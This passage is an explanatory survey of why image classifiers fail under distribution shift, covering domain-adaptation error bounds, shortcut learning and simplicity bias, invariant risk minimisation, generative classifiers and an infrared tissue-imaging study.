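P is the number of clouds, and N is roughly the number of random measurements of each point needed to keep the clouds separable. D is the effective dimension, the number of task-relevant directions in which each cloud spreads. R is the effective radius of the clouds. Ψ, the utility, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds inefficiently. With P = 2, D = 10, Ψ = 0.9 and R = 1, N is about 11. Halving D halves N, so a lower effective dimension makes the training classes easier to separate.

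But networks with lower D and Ψ were less accurate on new classes. Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, kept their representations fixed and trained a new final classifier on other classes, such as those in CIFAR-100. D and Ψ predicted accuracy on the new classes much better than ordinary test accuracy did.

The team then compared two published sets of weights for each of several ImageNet networks. When one set had both higher D and higher Ψ, they predicted that it would do better on new classes. This prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Across the full set of networks, the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on new classes only 37% of the time. The 126 comparisons came from 14 network designs, eight of them from the RegNet family. For the two largest vision transformers, the prediction from D and Ψ was right in only 5 of 18 cases.

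On distorted images of the training classes, however, ordinary test accuracy was a better predictor than D or Ψ, and the best overall, though it was not always reliable. Chou and colleagues suggest that low D and Ψ mean a network's features are too specialised for its training classes. They did not test this by changing the shape of the clouds and checking whether accuracy on new classes improved.

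## Why training settles on cues that fail elsewhere

The linear relationships between ordinary and shifted accuracy are empirical, and some of them do not hold. Theorists have also tried to prove in advance how much a classifier's error can grow when the distribution changes. Their bounds are of little use for sketches, because photographs alone do not determine how a network should label a drawing. The label it gives depends on the cues it learned in training.

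### What theory guarantees when the distribution changes

The simplest guarantee compares how often each image occurs in the two distributions. Let P be the training distribution, Q the test distribution and w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) the density ratio, the same weight that the standard correction for covariate shift uses. If each image keeps its correct label, the error under Q is the error under P with each image counted w(x) times:

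R_Q(f) = E_P[ w(x) · 1[f(x) ≠ y] ] ≤ B · R_P(f)

Here B is the largest value of w(x). If birds photographed from below rise from 2% of images to 20%, their ratio is 10, and the ratio for all other images is 80/98, or 0.82. A classifier with 5% error under P could then have at most 10 × 5% = 50% error under Q. Using the average squared ratio gives a tighter limit:

R_Q(f) ≤ √( E_P[w²] · R_P(f) )

In the example, E_P[w²] is 2.65 and the bound is 36%. The true maximum is about 22%, so both bounds are loose. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes et al., 2010) proves guarantees for weighted training when the ratio has no upper limit but its average square is finite.

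Like the weighting correction, both limits fail if the training distribution contains no sketches. Even if one training image in 10,000 were a sketch, B would be 10,000 for a test containing only sketches. The classifier's error under P would have to be below 0.005% to guarantee an error below 50% on that test.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced the ratio with a measure that ignores differences irrelevant to the classifiers under study. Their bound applies to two-class problems and holds for every classifier h in a set H:

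R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

The term λ is the lowest sum of error on P and error on Q that any single classifier in H can reach. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of images from P and some fraction of images from Q. The term ½d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of classifiers in H.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with combined error λ. When h is wrong on a test image, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement under Q. That rate exceeds their disagreement under P by at most ½d. Their disagreement under P is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*), since at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Adding these up gives R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½d + λ. With a training-distribution error of 5%, ½d of 10 points and λ = 4%, the error under Q is at most 19%.

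If a network can tell photographs from sketches, a flexible H will contain two classifiers that agree on every photograph and disagree on every sketch, since one can copy the other but reverse its answer on sketches. This makes ½d equal to 1, and the bound is vacuous even if some network in H labels both kinds of image perfectly. Researchers can estimate ½d by training a classifier to separate the two kinds and subtracting its two error rates from 1. If it errs on 1% of each, ½d is about 0.98. Limiting H to simpler functions would lower ½d but could raise λ.

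A classifier can do well on unfamiliar kinds of images even when the theoretical bound on its error is vacuous. Mayilvahanan and colleagues built filters on top of a CLIP model that accurately separate renditions from other images, yet CLIP labels about 60% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly.

Even a method that studies unlabelled sketches during training can't solve the problem in general. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that unless both ½d and λ are small, no method can guarantee success without labelled examples from the test distribution, even under covariate shift. In one of their examples, the data are closely spaced points on a line. Odd-numbered points, labelled 0, occur only in training, and even-numbered points, labelled 1, occur only in testing. Each point has a fixed label, so covariate shift holds, and ½d is tiny for classifiers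 that cut the line at one place. But a classifier trained on the odd points gets nearly every even point wrong, because λ is close to 1.

A network trained on photographs won't necessarily recognize a drawing of a bird. Many functions fit the photographs equally well but classify drawings differently, and which one the network learns depends on the inductive bias of training.

### Two cues, one of them unreliable

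In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped many failures of neural networks under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not under other conditions. If most training photographs of cows show grass and most of camels show sand, a network can label most of them correctly from the ground alone, but may then mislabel a cow on a beach.

There are two familiar explanations for this. Shape may be an imperfect guide in the training images, so that the most accurate classifier has to use the background as well. Alternatively, the background may be easier to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that classifiers can come to rely on the background even when neither is true. Their argument is easiest to follow with a classifier that has only two cues:

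score = a·s + b·g

Suppose a classifier separates cows from camels using two cues. The shape cue s is positive for every cow and negative for every camel. The background cue g is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it matches the label (cows on grass, camels on sand) in only a share p of the training images. The classifier adds the cues, with a positive weight on s and weight b on g, and labels the image "cow" when the total is positive. Setting b to zero would give perfect accuracy on any background.

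With the usual loss functions, gradient descent on a linear classifier like this one eventually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights, measured by a² + b², that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. If all shapes are equally clear, with s = ±1, the typical images require a + b ≥ 1 and the atypical ones, such as cows on sand, require a − b ≥ 1. The smallest weights satisfying both are a = 1 and b = 0. The final classifier therefore ignores the background however rare the atypical images are, as long as there is at least one for each animal.

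Real shapes vary in clarity, and a large group of images will usually include harder ones than a small group. Suppose the least clear shape has a strength of 0.5 among the typical images and 2 among the far fewer atypical ones. The requirements become

0.5a + b ≥ 1 and 2a − b ≥ 1

A classifier that uses only shape needs a = 2, which gives a² + b² = 4. The weights a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 also satisfy both requirements but give a² + b² = 1, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. It labels every training image correctly, but it gives a new cow on sand with a shape strength of 0.5 a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and misclassifies it as a camel.

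Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version. Let r be the size of the weights that a shape-only classifier needs for the atypical images, divided by the size it needs for all the images. With a background cue of ±1,

1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example, r = 0.5/2 = 0.25, so b must lie between 0 and 3. If r fell to 0.01, b would be at least 0.8. If r were 1, b could not be positive. The theorem suggests that adding only typical photographs can increase reliance on the background, because the shape-only solution then needs a larger weight norm while the atypical group is unaffected.

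The argument depends on the required weights growing with the number of images. The team confirmed this growth for linear classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR10 photographs. They suspected that it happens because larger samples contain harder images, but did not explain it further. They also used the geometry to interpret some failures of deep networks. In one experiment, they tinted most training photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and animal. When they tinted every test image green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more.

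### Training that stops too early

When all shapes are equally clear, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but training can stop long before it reaches that classifier. If the loss for each image is exp(−y × score), with y = +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and both weights start at zero, every image counts equally at first. Shape is always right, so its weight a starts growing at a rate proportional to 1. The background is right in a share p of images and wrong in the rest, so its weight b starts growing at a rate proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With p = 0.9, b at first grows 80% as fast as a.

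With very small steps, we can solve for both weights after training time t:

a = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

b = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

The background weight rises to ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.10, and stays there. It matters less over time only because a keeps growing, and a grows logarithmically:

| Training time t | Shape weight a | Background weight b | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
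| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

At t = 100, the classifier still recognises a cow on sand if the cow's shape is as clear as those in training, but fails if it is less than about a quarter as clear. b/a declines even more slowly when the link between background and label is stronger.

To separate this effect from geometry in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a training set in which every image appeared twice, once with an added cue that matched its label and once with a cue that didn't. They then copied the matching versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying images changes the pace of training without changing the geometry. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the added cue, both for digits and for CIFAR10 photographs.

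Geometry and slow convergence together explain why linear classifiers fail on such simple tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks trained on real photographs to fail in other ways too, and they doubt that one remedy will fix every failure.

### When the simplest cue wins

Wilson credits a preference for simple functions with much of the success of neural networks on ordinary test images. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the same preference, which they call simplicity bias, makes networks fail when the distribution changes. They tested this on artificial data, where they could control how simple each cue was.

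They measured a cue's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as the cue allows. A linear cue needs one piece, since all positive examples lie on one side. A "5-slab" cue needs four, since the two classes alternate in five bands. To test whether a network used a cue, they replaced the cue's value in each test example with its value from another example chosen at random. If the network's answers stayed the same, it had ignored the cue.

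In one experiment, each example had one linear cue and 249 complex ones, and any one of them alone was enough to identify the class. Shuffling all 249 complex cues had no effect on how well the trained networks separated the classes, but shuffling the linear cue reduced their performance to chance. Yet the networks learned the complex cues perfectly when the linear one was removed.

The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits on top of CIFAR10 photographs, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four well-known convolutional networks learned only the digits, although GoogLeNet, one of the four, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

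More surprisingly, the networks still relied on the linear cue alone when it allowed only 95% accuracy and each complex cue allowed 100%. They scored 94% to 95% on new examples but fitted at least 98% of their training examples, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions to the linear cue. Searching over learning rates and other settings, combining several networks, and training on adversarially altered examples all failed to make them use the complex cues.

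These experiments show that gradient descent can ignore a reliable cue in favour of a simpler, less reliable one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that extending this result to photographs is a conjecture. It holds only if the cues that fail on sketches or in new settings are the simpler ones. In the cow and camel example, the background was no simpler than shape, so a cue doesn't have to be simpler to become a shortcut.

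### Training methods that target the choice of cue

If networks fail because training settles on the wrong cues, methods that change the choice should raise accuracy on shifted images. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training images from several sources and looks for cues that work equally well in all of them. Let Lₑ(c) be the average loss on source e when the network's scores are all multiplied by c. A common version of the method minimises

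Σₑ [ Lₑ(1) + μ · L′ₑ(1)² ]

The derivative L′ₑ(1) is zero when making the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss on source e. The strength of the penalty is set by μ. Suppose the background matches the label in 90% of images from one source and 70% from another. For a classifier that uses only the background, the score that minimizes the usual loss is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 on the first source and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 on the second. No single score minimizes the loss on both, so this classifier always has a penalty above zero. Shape has the same relation to the label in both sources, so a classifier that uses shape instead can have a penalty of zero.

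The method can't detect a shortcut that works equally well in every source. Fur is a good cue for cats in photographs from any website, so a network that relies on fur could satisfy the penalty and still fail on pencil drawings.

Group-robust training requires knowing which group each training image belongs to, such as cows on grass or cows on sand. The developer then minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst, which removes the incentive to ignore a small group. This has little effect once a large network fits every training image, for the same reason that giving rare classes more weight has little effect.

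In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many of these methods in a common testing framework, DomainBed, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training was hard to beat. Nagarajan and colleagues take this to mean that nobody has yet found a substantial improvement, not that ordinary training is adequate. They also note that standard collections offer only three or four training sources, too few to represent the range of conditions a classifier might meet.

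DomainBed's weak results don't refute the idea that networks fail because they rely on the wrong cues, because a method can target the right cause and still lack the training sources needed to tell reliable cues from shortcuts. But the results do mean that the idea has not yet passed its most useful test, which is predicting what change in training will help.

### Classifiers that model how a class looks

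An ordinary classifier needs to learn only what separates the classes. A generative classifier learns how images of each class look, then picks the class that makes the given picture most probable. Because it has to account for the whole picture, it is less able to rely on one convenient cue.

In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three image generators into classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To classify a picture with either one, they added noise to it and had the model reconstruct it once for each class, using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog." They chose the class whose reconstruction came closest to the original. The third, Parti, builds images piece by piece and can compute a picture's probability directly.

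The table covers the 17 sets of altered images from the 2021 comparison with people. The shape bias figures come from the cue-conflict pictures, on which people average 96%.

| Model | Shape bias | Average accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one caption per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
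| CLIP, 80 captions per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B (ordinary classifier, 4 billion images) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 trained with diffusion noise | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |

Imagen had the most human-like shape bias and the most human-like mistakes of any model in the comparison, although people still agreed with one another far more closely than it agreed with them. It was only as accurate as CLIP with 80 captions, and 9 points less accurate than ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. Imagen also did poorly on rotated pictures and on pictures reduced to their fine detail.

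Diffusion noise may account for part of the shape bias, because it hides fine texture. Training a ResNet-50 with similar noise raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%. Adding the noise at test time too raised it to 78%, but accuracy fell to 43%. Imagen also worked with images of only 64 × 64 pixels, which contain little fine texture. Parti uses no diffusion noise and still reached a shape bias of 92%, so noise can't be the full explanation. None of these comparisons holds the training images constant, so they can't isolate the effect of modelling whole images.

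*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) gives more direct support. It argues that generative classifiers learn both the reliable cues and the shortcuts, whereas ordinary classifiers may learn only the shortcuts. In its experiments, generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones on five standard image and text benchmarks where the test data differs from the training data, although their training didn't specify which cues to avoid.

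### A recent test on infrared images

In *Anatomy of a Failure* (May 2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues photographed prostate tissue from 14 patients in infrared, at ten wavelengths, then stained the same tissue with the usual dyes and photographed it in colour. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to detect tumours in small tiles from one kind of image or the other, and tested them on new patients.

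The infrared images contain more chemical information than the stained images, but networks trained on them scored 76.4%, compared with 83.9% for networks trained on stained images. Accuracy rose to 83.2% when another network translated the infrared images into artificial stained ones, so the infrared images already contained the information needed for the higher score.

The team then blurred each infrared tile into a single average spectrum, with no spatial detail, and retrained the networks. Accuracy changed by less than half a point, whereas the same treatment lowered accuracy on the stained images by more than 20 points. The infrared networks had evidently gained nothing useful from the arrangement of the tissue.

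Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias. A tile's average spectrum is easy to learn and is enough to classify about 83% of training tiles correctly, so few errors remain to push the network towards spatial patterns. In support, they found that networks trained on stained images relied less on colour and more on texture for harder tiles, while the infrared networks relied mainly on colour throughout. Networks trained on a single wavelength also used less fine detail when that wavelength was more informative by itself.

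This evidence fits simplicity bias but doesn't establish it. Nobody varied the simplicity of the spectrum while holding everything else constant, as Shah and colleagues could with artificial cues. Experts labelled the tiles using the stained images, which may have favoured the networks trained on those images. The spectrum is also a poor example of a shortcut, since it is partly a sign of disease and was enough to classify 76% of tiles from new patients correctly. Oh and colleagues write that the failure is not universal, citing related work in which spatial context helped networks classify infrared images.

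They also tried many remedies. Two versions of invariant risk minimisation raised accuracy by about 2.8 points, and the best method that gives difficult examples more weight raised it by 4.0. Combining infrared images with the artificial stained ones raised it by 8.3. The small gain from invariant risk minimisation doesn't settle how well the method works, because the team made its "sources" by adding random noise to the wavelengths, which doesn't necessarily make the unreliable cues vary in the way the method needs. The study also had only 14 patients, and the uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals of roughly 4 to 8 points either way.

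### Cues that nobody can list

Shah and colleagues could count the pieces in each boundary because they had built every cue themselves. Oh and colleagues could isolate the spectrum by averaging each tile. A photograph of a cat has no predefined set of cues. The cat's outline, fur, whiskers, colours and surroundings overlap in the same pixels, and a network may use a combination that people have no name for. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature, which is why earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial images.

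Even with an agreed list, the ranking of cues by simplicity would depend on the network and its training. Ordinary ImageNet networks prefer texture, which makes it seem the simpler cue, but Hermann and colleagues traced much of that preference to random cropping during training. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut and with equal numbers of images in each group, if one group is more complex than another for that model.

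If "simple" just means whatever a network learns first, simplicity bias is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. To predict which drawings a network will mislabel, a researcher would need to measure how simple its possible cues are before training it. Even that might not be enough, because the random seed can also affect the outcome, as D'Amour and colleagues found.
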